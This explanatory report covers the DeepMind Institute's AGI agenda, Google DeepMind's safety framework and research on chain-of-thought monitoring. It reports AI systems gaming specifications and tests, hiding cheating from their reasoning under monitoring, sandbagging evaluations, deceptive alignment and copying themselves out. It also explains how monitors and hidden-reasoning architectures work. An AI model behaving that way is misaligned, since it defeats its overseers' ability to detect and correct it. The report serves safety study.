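# The DeepMind Institute's research agenda: building AGI safely and governing communities of AI agents

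## What is the DeepMind Institute, and what does it propose to study?

The DeepMind Institute (DMI) is an online platform for essays and debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do every kind of mental work people can. Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, launched it on 16 September 2026. Its stated subjects include how to create AGI safely, what rules and oversight AI agents need when they deal with one another, and how AGI may affect science, education, the economy, policy and philosophy.

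Three directors lead the institute, and *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) lists their other posts. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is Google DeepMind's Chief AGI Scientist and the institute's managing editor. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, chairs Google DeepMind and is Alphabet's chief scientist. James Manyika is Google's president of research, labs, technology and society.

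Hassabis had given up running Google DeepMind day to day only weeks earlier, in a reorganisation in August 2026. Fortune (2025) had described him as DeepMind's chief executive in April 2025. *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion*, a French report on the site Developpez.com, describes the institute as a think tank inside the company and a new outlet for Hassabis's efforts to prepare society for AGI. All three directors are senior figures at Google or its parent, but judging by these titles, none of them now manages the laboratory that builds the models.

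Researchers from Google DeepMind, Google and the wider research community may publish on the platform. The institute's directors write in a launch essay, quoted by Curi (2026) in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, that contributors "will not always agree, and they will likely change their minds". They founded the institute because they believe society needs broad debate before it can reach a consensus on AGI. Curi adds that the institute also aims to make complex academic research accessible to the public. At least one author in the first batch, Stephen Cave, came from outside the company. Cave, who wrote *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026), is academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge.

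On its home page, the DeepMind Institute describes its pieces as "conversation starters" that reflect each author's ideas and research, and adds that they "should not be read as Google's official view". A proposal in one essay therefore doesn't commit Google or the other authors, and essays may contradict each other. The disclaimer does not make the institute independent of the company, whose executives direct it.

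### The definition of AGI

In the launch essay, Legg, Manyika and Hassabis define AGI as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Hassabis had already insisted on all of them, including the highest levels of creativity, in an interview that CMSWire published. He said the system would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture of its own, not just solve an equation or a conjecture. In the same interview, he rejected OpenAI head Sam Altman's suggestion that the field has more or less passed AGI and should move on to superintelligence, and said he did not want AGI to become "a marketing term for commercial gain".

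Three years before the launch, Legg had co-written a rather different scheme with Meredith Ringel Morris and other colleagues at Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI* (2023) grades AI systems on generality and performance. Generality is whether a system handles a single well-defined task or a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance is measured against people. An "emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system has to reach a level on most tasks, but not all, to be graded at that level. By this measure, the chatbots of 2023, including ChatGPT, already counted as emerging AGI.

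Suppose a system beats 95% of skilled adults on nine out of ten kinds of cognitive task but does worse than an ordinary person on the tenth. It would count as an expert-level AGI under the 2023 scheme, but not as AGI under the launch essay's definition, because it lacks one capability.

Morris and colleagues defined AGI in degrees because they wanted to describe a path to it, not a single endpoint. The single threshold has one advantage, which is that no developer can meet it by pointing to a few spectacular results. But it doesn't work well for tracking progress, and people can easily dispute whether a system has met it.

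AGI has not arrived by the directors' own standard. Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare it achieved, as Constantin reports. In the launch essay, the directors concede that current systems still fail at some basic tasks and lack consistency and creativity. The inconsistency is presumably the familiar pattern in which a model solves a very hard problem and then fails at an easy one. The directors "expect those gaps to be closed soon".

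"Soon" doesn't specify a year. The directors' earlier forecasts give some idea of what they may mean, although they may well have changed their views since. Fortune reported in April 2025 that Legg had for decades held to a median forecast of 2028 for AGI, meaning he thought it was as likely as not to arrive by then. A month earlier, his co-founder Hassabis had said that AGI would probably come in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

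It is also unclear how anyone would confirm that the gaps had closed. Showing that a system has all the cognitive capabilities of the brain requires a list of those capabilities and a test for each. In 2023, Morris and colleagues did not offer a benchmark, arguing that nobody can list every task a general intelligence could perform, and suggested that any such test would have to keep growing. The problem seems more severe for the definition in the launch essay, because a system that passed most of the tests but not all would not qualify.

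### Agents, and the harms at issue

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and taking actions. A chatbot asked about trains to Lyon lists departures. An agent asked to arrange the trip searches the timetables, compares fares, buys a ticket and adds the trip to a calendar. An agent's mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's wrong answer because its actions change things outside the conversation.

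A community of agents consists of many agents that interact with one another, whether they have one owner or several. A software company might run several hundred coding agents that pass work among themselves. Shopping agents from different households might bargain with sales agents from different shops. The software company can give all its agents the same instructions and switch them all off. Nobody has that power over all the shopping and sales agents, so managing them becomes a governance problem rather than an engineering one.

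Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system that does what they want. For example, a criminal might have a model write code to break into a hospital's network. Misalignment is a fault in the system itself, which pursues something its developers did not intend. For example, developers may reward a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests, and the agent may learn to edit the tests.

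Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment is one possible cause. Developers can retrain or shut down a misaligned coding agent as long as they notice the problem and the agent cannot prevent them. If either condition fails, the same flaw becomes much more serious.

The directors' worries mostly fit these terms. Their launch essay names cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns, and both are largely matters of misuse. It associates loss of control with "future self-improving systems", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Some harms in a community of agents fit the terms less well. For example, two pricing agents with different owners might each follow instructions to maximise profit and together keep prices high, though nobody asked them to. This would happen without any user misusing an agent or any agent departing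 from its instructions.

### The subjects, one by one

**Creating AGI safely.** The launch-day essay on this subject is *The case for reasoning transparency* (2026), by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, safety researchers at Google DeepMind. They ask how developers can go on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers, and so watch for scheming and deception. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, takes the subject further, to artificial superintelligence, or AI beyond the human level. Tim Genewein, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, considers four routes from AGI to superintelligence:

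- larger models and more data
- shifts to new technical paradigms
- better coordination among agents
- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems

Recursive self-improvement is also where the directors fear a loss of control. The institute files Genewein's essay under AI development rather than safety, but the essay's stated topics include the risks of the transition, so it bears on both.

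**Rules and oversight for interacting agents.** In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may come from societies of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model. They ask how people can orchestrate, govern and live within such a network. Orchestration here means the software and procedures that divide work among several models, tools and people and combine the results. The suggestion somewhat complicates the launch essay's definition of AGI as having all the capabilities of the brain. If a network can meet that definition while none of its members does, tests of one model at a time could miss the arrival of AGI. Manyika is an author of both pieces. *Cheaters and whistleblowers in the agent swarm* (2026) also belongs under this heading.

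**Science.** Legg told Axios that AI will drive "all kinds of advances in science" and that, because science is international, a breakthrough in China, Japan or the United States advances one global community. By 19 November the institute's site had six categories: science and mathematics; AI development; economics; safety; policy and governance; and ethics, philosophy and society.

None of those six categories is about education, which appears to be the least developed of the stated subjects. Interacting agents also have no category of their own, but at least two essays deal with them.

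**The economy.** In *Economic policy for AGI* (2026), Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas evaluate eleven policies for responding to the economic disruption that increasingly capable and widespread AI may bring.

**Policy.** In *A framework for frontier AI and the dawning of a new age* (2026), which appeared on X before the institute republished it, Hassabis asks who should test the most capable models, and when. A Ukrainian report on the launch, *Google DeepMind запускає інститут для розширення дискусії щодо загального ШІ* (Сизов, 2026), summarises his proposal as a US-led standards body to which developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Manyika took a more international view in an interview with Axios, doubting that anyone can think about AI safety and responsibility country by country. The two positions are compatible if other countries accept or copy the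 American body, but less so otherwise.

Curi also lists a piece on "global access" among the inaugural publications, but the home page had no such essay on launch day. The piece is probably *The case for global benefit from AI* (2026), which appeared in the site's menu later.

**Philosophy.** Cave asks which transformations people should want from AGI, because he thinks avoiding catastrophe is not enough. He draws on the turmoil of the twentieth century to defend a pragmatic utopianism of "humility and hope".

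The table matches these subjects to eight essays. Seven were listed with the launch essay on the site's menu in the autumn, and the eighth is Genewein's November essay. The institute may have published others by December, so an empty row means only that none of these eight is mainly about the subject.

| Subject | Essays | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Creating AGI safely | *The case for reasoning transparency* (Shah and Dragan) | 16 September |
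| | *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein) | 19 November |
| Rules and oversight for interacting agents | *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton and colleagues) | 24 September |
| | *Cheaters and whistleblowers in the agent swarm* | Autumn |
| Science | None of the eight | |
| Education | None of the eight | |
| The economy | *Economic policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas) | 16 September |
| Policy | *A framework for frontier AI and the dawning of a new age* (Hassabis) | 16 September |
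| | *The case for global benefit from AI* | Autumn |
| Philosophy | *Principles for a New Utopianism* (Cave) | 16 September |

### A list of questions and a venue

The institute's agenda is a list of questions and a place to publish answers, without the hypotheses, planned experiments and deadlines usual in a research programme. On launch day, the DeepMind Institute's home page carried the launch essay, four further essays and the disclaimer. It listed no budget, staff, timetable or programme of experiments, and had no instructions for outside researchers who might want to contribute. Curi, working from an announcement the institute had shared with Axios, reports none of these either. The launch coverage describes only the roles of the three directors, one of whom is also the editor.

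A venue of this kind can still be useful. Several of its contributors hold posts from which they could act on what they write, and some of the essays are specific enough to dispute. For example, Jacobs and Imas compare a fixed set of policies, and Hassabis specifies how many days his testing period would last. But the agenda has no milestones against which to measure progress, and the institute has not committed itself to answering any of its questions. The directors say they want a consensus but also that their contributors will disagree. They don't explain how they would reach that consensus, beyond publication and discussion.

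This also means that the evidence has to come from work done elsewhere. Much of the evidence on safety comes from Google DeepMind, whose researchers set out their approach in April 2025 in a 145-page paper co-written by Legg. Fortune noted at the time that the paper warned of "severe harm" from AGI, and even of human extinction, without saying how extinction might happen. Most of the paper covered steps that Google DeepMind and other laboratories should take to reduce the danger.

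## How did Google DeepMind approach AGI safety before the institute?

Google DeepMind's safety research began with much simpler systems. In the late 2010s, its researchers collected examples of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its objective as written without doing what its designers intended. For example, one agent was rewarded for the height of a red block's underside, so it flipped the block over instead of stacking it on another. The researchers also developed reward modelling, in which a second model learns from people's judgements which behaviour is good and then supplies the reward, so nobody has to write the objective as a formula.

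Reward modelling works only while people can tell good behaviour from bad. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) covers, among other topics, what developers should do when people no longer can. Its thirty authors include Legg and Dragan, who together wrote the institute's essay on reasoning transparency. Shah, Irpan and colleagues call the 145-page paper a roadmap, with many problems still to solve.

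### Four kinds of risk

The paper covers only severe harm, meaning incidents big enough to significantly harm humanity. Human extinction clearly counts, and a fatal self-driving car crash doesn't, because cars with human drivers crash fatally all the time. The paper sets no exact threshold and leaves the cases in between for society to decide.

For most risks, Google DeepMind favoured releasing a technology in stages, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. That doesn't work for severe harm, because the first incident may already be a disaster. Google DeepMind compared this problem to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by theory. The drawback of precaution is that developers must choose safeguards on little evidence, and some may turn out to be useless or harmful.

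Shah and colleagues sort risks largely by who, if anyone, intends harm, because the remedies differ. In their example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The same outage would be misuse if a user had told the agent to cause it, and misalignment if the agent knew what would happen and went ahead against its developer's intent. It would be a structural risk if agents from several companies, each behaving reasonably, together overloaded the line, so that no change to any one agent or person would have prevented it.

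"Knowing" has a very broad meaning here, covering both a model with an instinctive bias and a model whose training has convinced it that some harmful action is good. The four kinds can also combine, for example when a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers.

The paper focuses on misuse and misalignment and sets the other two risks aside for different reasons. Mistakes involve no adversary, so the authors expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, to handle most of them. Such practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, although the authors acknowledge that this is partly because they set a high bar for "severe". The comparison with people may understate the risk, because many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once, which people seldom do.

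The paper calls structural risks a much bigger category, in which each risk tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that a single AI developer cannot create.

### Assumptions about how AI will develop

The paper focuses on a system at the "virtuoso" level of the 2023 scheme that Legg co-wrote, on a par with the top 1% of skilled people, and renames this level "exceptional". The researchers expect such a system to come from the current paradigm, in which large models learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors.

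Google DeepMind's researchers saw no fundamental obstacle that would keep the current AI paradigm from surpassing human ability, so their plan didn't rely on human supervisors alone. They were highly uncertain about timing but found it plausible that powerful systems would exist by 2030, so they preferred safeguards that developers could quickly add to existing training methods. Other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but could arrive too late. The researchers also found it plausible that AI would begin to improve itself recursively, which would leave people little time to react.

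The approach also relies heavily on an assumption called approximate continuity, which is that general capabilities will not leap far ahead while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If this is correct, a laboratory can test its safeguards on each generation of models and correct them before the next.

The continuity assumption ties progress in capabilities to inputs such as research effort, not to calendar time. If automated researchers multiplied total research effort tenfold within a year, capabilities could advance by several ordinary years' worth without breaking the assumption. Developers would still pass through every intermediate stage, but a stage might last weeks. The plan can work under fast progress only if safety testing speeds up too, and Google DeepMind suggests that AI may have to take over more of that testing.

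### The main techniques

The strategy against misuse is to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, limit risky functions to vetted users, and guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can strip out the safeguards. Deleting a dangerous capability altogether would be better, but Shah and colleagues report that this has so far proved elusive. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, then tries to break the defences. Real attackers may put in much more effort, so Shah and colleagues would give the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work.

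Developers have two lines of defence against misalignment. They try to train a model that pursues the intended goal, and they also prepare in case they have failed. To prepare, they borrow from computer security and limit the model's permissions, as they would for an employee they don't trust. They also monitor the whole system, using automated checks that take little compute and pass suspicious cases up to more capable ones.

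The training side depends on amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people judge the work of AI. Suppose a model reads the 400-page report of a drug trial and concludes that the drug is safe. A doctor has to decide whether that answer deserves a reward, but has only an hour. The process might go like this:

1. A second copy of the model reads the same report and looks for flaws in the conclusion.
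2. It objects that the first copy ignored 31 patients who left the trial early, and cites a table on page 212 that gives liver damage as the usual reason.
3. The first copy replies that these patients had liver disease before the trial began. The second copy cites the page with their admission tests, which were normal.
4. The doctor reads the two pages, accepts the objection and marks the conclusion down.
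5. Training makes answers like the first copy's less likely, and objections like the second copy's more likely.

The doctor could not have judged the whole report but could judge whether two pages supported one objection. Shah and colleagues describe a version in which both copies produce answers and each tries to show the human judge the flaws in the other's answer. The researchers aim for a verdict as good as the one the judge would reach with a full understanding of the model's reasons and unlimited time to reflect.

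This method is appealing because the critic improves along with the model it criticises. To hide a flaw, a model has to get it past an equally able opponent that has an incentive to find it. But the method assumes that hard questions break down into ones people can answer, which the authors present as a hypothesis. They note that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, in which case developers would have to model the bias and correct for it. Two copies of one model may also share a blind spot, and if both overlook the missing patients, the doctor will too.

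Even perfect verdicts would cover only the situations that came up in training. The paper therefore adds robust training, which means searching for inputs that make the model fail and training on those too. It also calls for progress in interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally, but says the field isn't yet mature enough to check whether a model only appears to be aligned.

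Google DeepMind proposed showing that a system is safe through a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The simplest argument is that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. Google DeepMind thought this argument was appropriate for the models of early 2025 but might soon stop applying. After that, a developer would have to argue either that it would catch the model in time or that training gave the model the right goals, both of which are harder to demonstrate.

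### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind applies the misuse part of this strategy through its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for testing the company's most capable models and deciding whether to release them. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026 (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026), was still the latest in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

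The framework is built around critical capability levels, which are thresholds at which a model without added safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set one, staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could cause the harm, then work out the minimum set of capabilities it would need. Version 3.1 also has tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe.

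The table gives all seven thresholds. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The help a model gives is measured relative to a world without generative AI. The security levels come from a scale by the research organisation RAND, on which higher levels protect a model's weights against stronger attackers.

| Domain | Threshold | What the model can do | Recommended security |
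|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Tracked | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant harm | None specified |
| CBRN | Critical | Help the same actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber | Critical | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Critical, exploratory | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
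| AI research and misalignment | Tracked | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | None specified |
| AI research and misalignment | Critical, acceleration | Has already sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | 3 |
| AI research and misalignment | Critical, automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

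Level 2+ is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google DeepMind accepts that states might want a model that is very good at cyberattacks, but argues that stronger protection would hold back innovation too much and that automated defences could reduce the effects of a theft.

Google tests a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. The main tests are early warning evaluations, which are sets of tasks modelled on specific threats. Evaluators give the model tools and extra computing power where appropriate, because outsiders would do the same. For the AI research thresholds, they can also look at how much Google's own research has sped up, since the company doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than it does.

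Each critical level has an alert threshold just below it. A model that crosses this threshold may reach the critical level before the next round of tests, so staff assess how close it is and draw up a response plan, which usually consists of safeguards. If staff judge that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still far off, they may move the alert threshold instead.

A model that reaches a critical level can still be generally released if staff write a safety case and an internal governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. Its weights also need the recommended security, or another level Google judges adequate. For the misuse thresholds, Google requires approval only for releases outside the company. For AI research and misalignment, it also requires approval for risky internal uses, such as having a model build the company's own security infrastructure, because a misaligned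 model could do damage without being released. If a model poses a material risk to public safety that safeguards don't address, Google "aims" to tell the relevant government authorities but does not promise to.

### How misalignment and manipulation came in

The thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* have changed a good deal in two years. Version 1.0, from May 2024, covered four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. It had no separate domain for misalignment or manipulation.

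Google DeepMind added misalignment to its Frontier Safety Framework with version 2.0 in February 2025. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, summarises the framework as covering misuse and deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) also introduced recommended security levels and said it had already used the framework to evaluate Gemini 2.0.

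Version 3.0 followed in September 2025 and added harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had also sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest governance. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published that November, still listed an "exploratory approach" to misalignment separately from the four full risk domains.

Version 3.1 ended that separation by putting misalignment and AI research in one domain. The only threshold for evading oversight is a tracked one, the tier for harm that is not severe, even though its definition refers to a model significantly undermining human control. The domain's critical levels depend on speeding up or automating AI research. A model that was excellent at deceiving its supervisors but mediocre at AI research would therefore not need a safety case under this domain. Google DeepMind reasons that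 misalignment risks begin at the lower level and may become severe once a model can also accelerate AI development. That is plausible for the worst outcomes, but it depends on the assumption that a deceptive model without research skills could do only limited damage.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google launched Gemini 4 Argon around the start of October 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports that it went first to selected cyber defenders through the company's Fairwind Program. According to Google, the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. The same skill would also help an attacker, so the limited release is a fair example of the access restrictions in the April 2025 paper. It also serves another of that paper's aims, letting defenders repair weak points before attackers get similar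 tools.

An earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had shown growing cyber risk. It reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach to the new model on 13 October. Raluca Ada Popa, like Dragan, co-wrote the April 2025 paper. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the detailed results. The assessors tested the model against the critical levels for CBRN, cyber and manipulation, and arranged independent outside testing in each domain. In the CBRN tests, they also considered whether the model recognised that it was being evaluated and deliberately did badly, because a model that can hide its abilities could stay below any threshold. They also examined the safeguards,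 including how well these resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

Google reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. Some components of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved. If that is right, Argon is below both critical levels in this domain, since one requires substantially faster progress and the other requires full automation. By Google's account, the runaway loop that Shah and colleagues thought plausible had also not started inside Google by October 2026. Outsiders would find this hard to check, because the best evidence is the company's own rate of progress.

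The assessors looked at loss of control separately, and their alignment tests cover cheating, overreach and specification gaming. Specification gaming is the same problem as the flipped block, but the model now being tested for it can act on real computer systems.

### Objections to the framework

Critics mostly accept the idea of thresholds but object to who applies them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review in a newsletter on frontier AI risk, welcomes the tracked levels and the stricter security standard. But it calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. The governance section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but does not name the body that approves a release.

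Google DeepMind concedes some of this in the framework, saying that the science of risk assessment is still developing and that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It commits to reviewing the framework, and its own adherence to it, at least once a year. That doesn't really answer the complaint, because the company's own governance bodies conduct the reviews.

Outside testing is a better answer, provided readers know who did it. One complaint about the Gemini 3 report, published on the blog of AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, was that Google had not named its external testers, so nobody could ask them to confirm even basic facts. The amount of detail has also drawn criticism. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) rated the reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro's biological and chemical tests as moderately detailed. It rated Anthropic's reporting on Claude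 4 Opus higher and found none from DeepSeek on R1. Google had already been criticized for publishing Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety documents late, although it told Fortune that any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate". The Argon report, at more than ninety pages, is at least much fuller.

The rules for accepting risk have a more basic weakness. When staff decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they may take into account that a rival's equally capable model has weaker safeguards, because Google's release would then add little danger. Each such decision can be sensible, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all. Google DeepMind replies, in effect, that one company cannot fix this because its safeguards protect society only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection. This is a reasonable argument for common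 rules, but it leaves open how much a company should do until they exist.

### What the earlier work left open

Shah and colleagues identify the same gap in their paper. If one developer adds safeguards and another doesn't, a criminal can switch to the less secure system. The researchers consider governance at least as important as the technical work, but leave it out because it needs wider agreement. Among the institute's launch essays, Hassabis's proposal for a standards body addresses this gap most directly, since the body would apply similar tests to several companies' models.

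The largest omission is structural risk, which the April 2025 paper puts out of scope, although other researchers at the laboratory had studied interacting agents for years. In the framework, Google DeepMind says that powerful AI research capabilities could make structural risks worse, but it sets no threshold for what a group of agents can do together. Its testers try a model with tools and other aids, but they would still miss two pricing agents from different companies that settle on high prices, because each agent would pass its own tests.

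Google DeepMind comes close to acknowledging this limit when it explains its acceleration threshold. It expects faster AI research to come from systems of models built into workflows rather than from a single model. If dangerous capability can arise that way in research, it can presumably do so in other areas.

The technical work could still help. Shah and colleagues point out that if a developer can align a model to any chosen target, regulators gain the option of setting rules in loose, everyday terms. For example, a regulator could require that shopping agents not collude, without defining every form of collusion in code. Someone would still need the authority to impose the rule on every owner and a way to notice when agents break it. The institute's second priority, rules and oversight for interacting agents, covers these needs.

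Shah and colleagues also put off addressing the new risks that superintelligence might bring, because they expected continuous AI progress to provide warning before such systems arrived. Genewein's November essay discusses those risks.

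## Why keep an AI system's reasoning readable, and can readability be measured?

Part of Google DeepMind's defence against misalignment is to monitor what its models do. Monitoring works much better if the monitor can also read how a model reached a decision. This is possible with today's models because their chain of thought happens to be in ordinary language. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan want developers to keep it that way. On the DeepMind Institute's home page, the summary of their essay calls this text a window into an AI's reasoning and says, "We must strive to keep that window open."

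This conclusion assumes that the text reveals enough to be worth reading, that there is a real danger of losing it, and that developers have some control over whether that happens. Shah, whom the podcast 80,000 Hours introduces as Google DeepMind's head of AGI alignment and safety, had worked on these questions before, as had Dragan. Dragan and Legg co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which makes the case for reading models' reasoning. Shah advised that project, as Tomek Korbak mentions in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*.

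### What overseers can see

Korbak and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, argued that a monitor can search a model's reasoning for intent to misbehave. They accepted that this method, like every other known method of oversight, would miss some misbehaviour, and recommended using it alongside the others.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had already tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They gave programming tasks to a reasoning model, o3-mini, and had a weaker model, GPT-4o, read its chain of thought for signs that it was exploiting flaws in the scoring. One trick was to quit the tests early so that the program seemed to pass. A monitor that saw only the agent's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one that also read the reasoning caught 95%, according to Naru News' *An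 AI's "thinking" text* (2026). The weaker model's success is encouraging because people will presumably need to supervise systems more capable than their monitors.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that training gives a model no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning if developers reward only the outcome. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to protect it from this kind of training pressure. In OpenAI's 2025 research, a model penalised in training for what it wrote in its reasoning cheated less but didn't stop, and it no longer mentioned cheating in its reasoning, Naru News reports. Training can therefore stop a model's reasoning from revealing misbehaviour, even if the model's design doesn't change.

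### Why a Transformer has to write out long reasoning

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a type of neural network that reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens. To produce a token, the model runs a forward pass, in which information moves up through a stack of layers and each layer transforms the result of the one below. A layer can also use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, so information moves forwards through the text as well as up the stack. The model can return a result from the top of the stack to the bottom only by writing it as a token, which it then reads as new input.

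A Transformer can therefore do a huge number of things at once, but only a limited number in sequence. Sequential work is like a treasure hunt in which each clue gives the location of the next. Having more people doesn't help much, because nobody can start on the tenth clue before someone has solved the ninth. If a model with 60 layers could follow one clue per layer, it would get through at most 60 clues before it had to write something down. In a hunt with 500 clues, it would have to write at least eight notes, which a monitor could read.

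This is why Korbak and colleagues claim that thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks. "Hard" here means only that the task needs many steps in sequence. A question can be difficult for people but need few such steps, for example because it depends on an obscure fact that the model has memorised.

### Measuring the longest hidden computation

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without writing a readable intermediate step. Counting layers would give a rough version, but engineers can disagree about what counts as a layer, and some layers do more sequential work than others. The Google DeepMind researchers instead borrowed circuit depth from complexity theory, the study of how much computation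 a problem requires. The method goes as follows:

1. Write the model as a circuit of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number.
2. Mark the points in the circuit where a person could read the information. For an ordinary language model, these are the input and output tokens.
3. Find the longest path that runs from one readable point to another without passing through a third, and count the operations on it.

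Different circuits can compute the same function, so the definition takes the shallowest one. In symbols, for a network f with S parameters,

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of size polynomial in S of (max over paths P in C of Length(P)).

The opaque serial depth is the largest such value across all readable points, with each point treated as a function of the readable points just before it. The limit on circuit size rules out a giant lookup table, which would list the right output for every possible input and so make any computation look shallow.

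In practice, nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a large model. But any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the model's own code describes such a circuit. The main adjustment is to count an operation with many inputs as several steps. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps.

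Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of Google models with published designs, and wrote a program that automates the calculation. In the table, T is the number of tokens, and both bounds are for the longest text each model supports.

| Model | Formula | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 | 7,958 |
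| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep. Doubling the text length T adds only 20 operations to the largest model's bound. Ordinary scaling therefore adds hidden depth slowly. The absolute numbers are harder to interpret because most of these operations are steps in routine sums, and very few would correspond to anything like a thought.

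The program overestimates by about 28%, but it takes seconds, while a careful calculation by hand can take hours. It needs only a model's design, so a developer can run it before training. The researchers tried it on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and got 4,096. The figure for Gemma 3 12B, which has about as many active parameters, was 11,268. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower, although the comparison isn't like for like. Their example handled 512 tokens instead of Gemma's maximum, and they didn't hold the number of layers fixed. The difference in tokens explains little of the gap, because the formula for Gemma 3 12B still gives 8,626 at 512 tokens.

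### How a different design could close the window

The measure is most useful for comparing designs. Each move from one layer or token to the next counts as one step. In an ordinary Transformer with L = 60 layers, a hidden path has about 60 steps, even when the model processes T = 10,000 tokens, because the path can only move up through the layers.

Suppose that some layers also pass their internal state directly to the next token, as in a recurrent network. A hidden path can then go up through 60 layers and across 10,000 tokens, so its maximum length is about L + T = 10,060 steps, or 168 times as long as without these connections. The model could in principle reason from the first token to the last without any of that reasoning appearing in the text.

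Other designs go further by using a continuous latent chain of thought, in which the model feeds the top layer's internal state straight back into the bottom layer instead of writing a token. The path can then pass through all L layers at each of T token positions, which gives L × T steps.

| Design | Where hidden state can go | Longest hidden path | With L = 60, T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | Up | L | 60 |
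| Looped Transformer, four passes | Up, four times per token | 4 × L | 240 |
| Recurrent network | Up and across | L + T | 10,060 |
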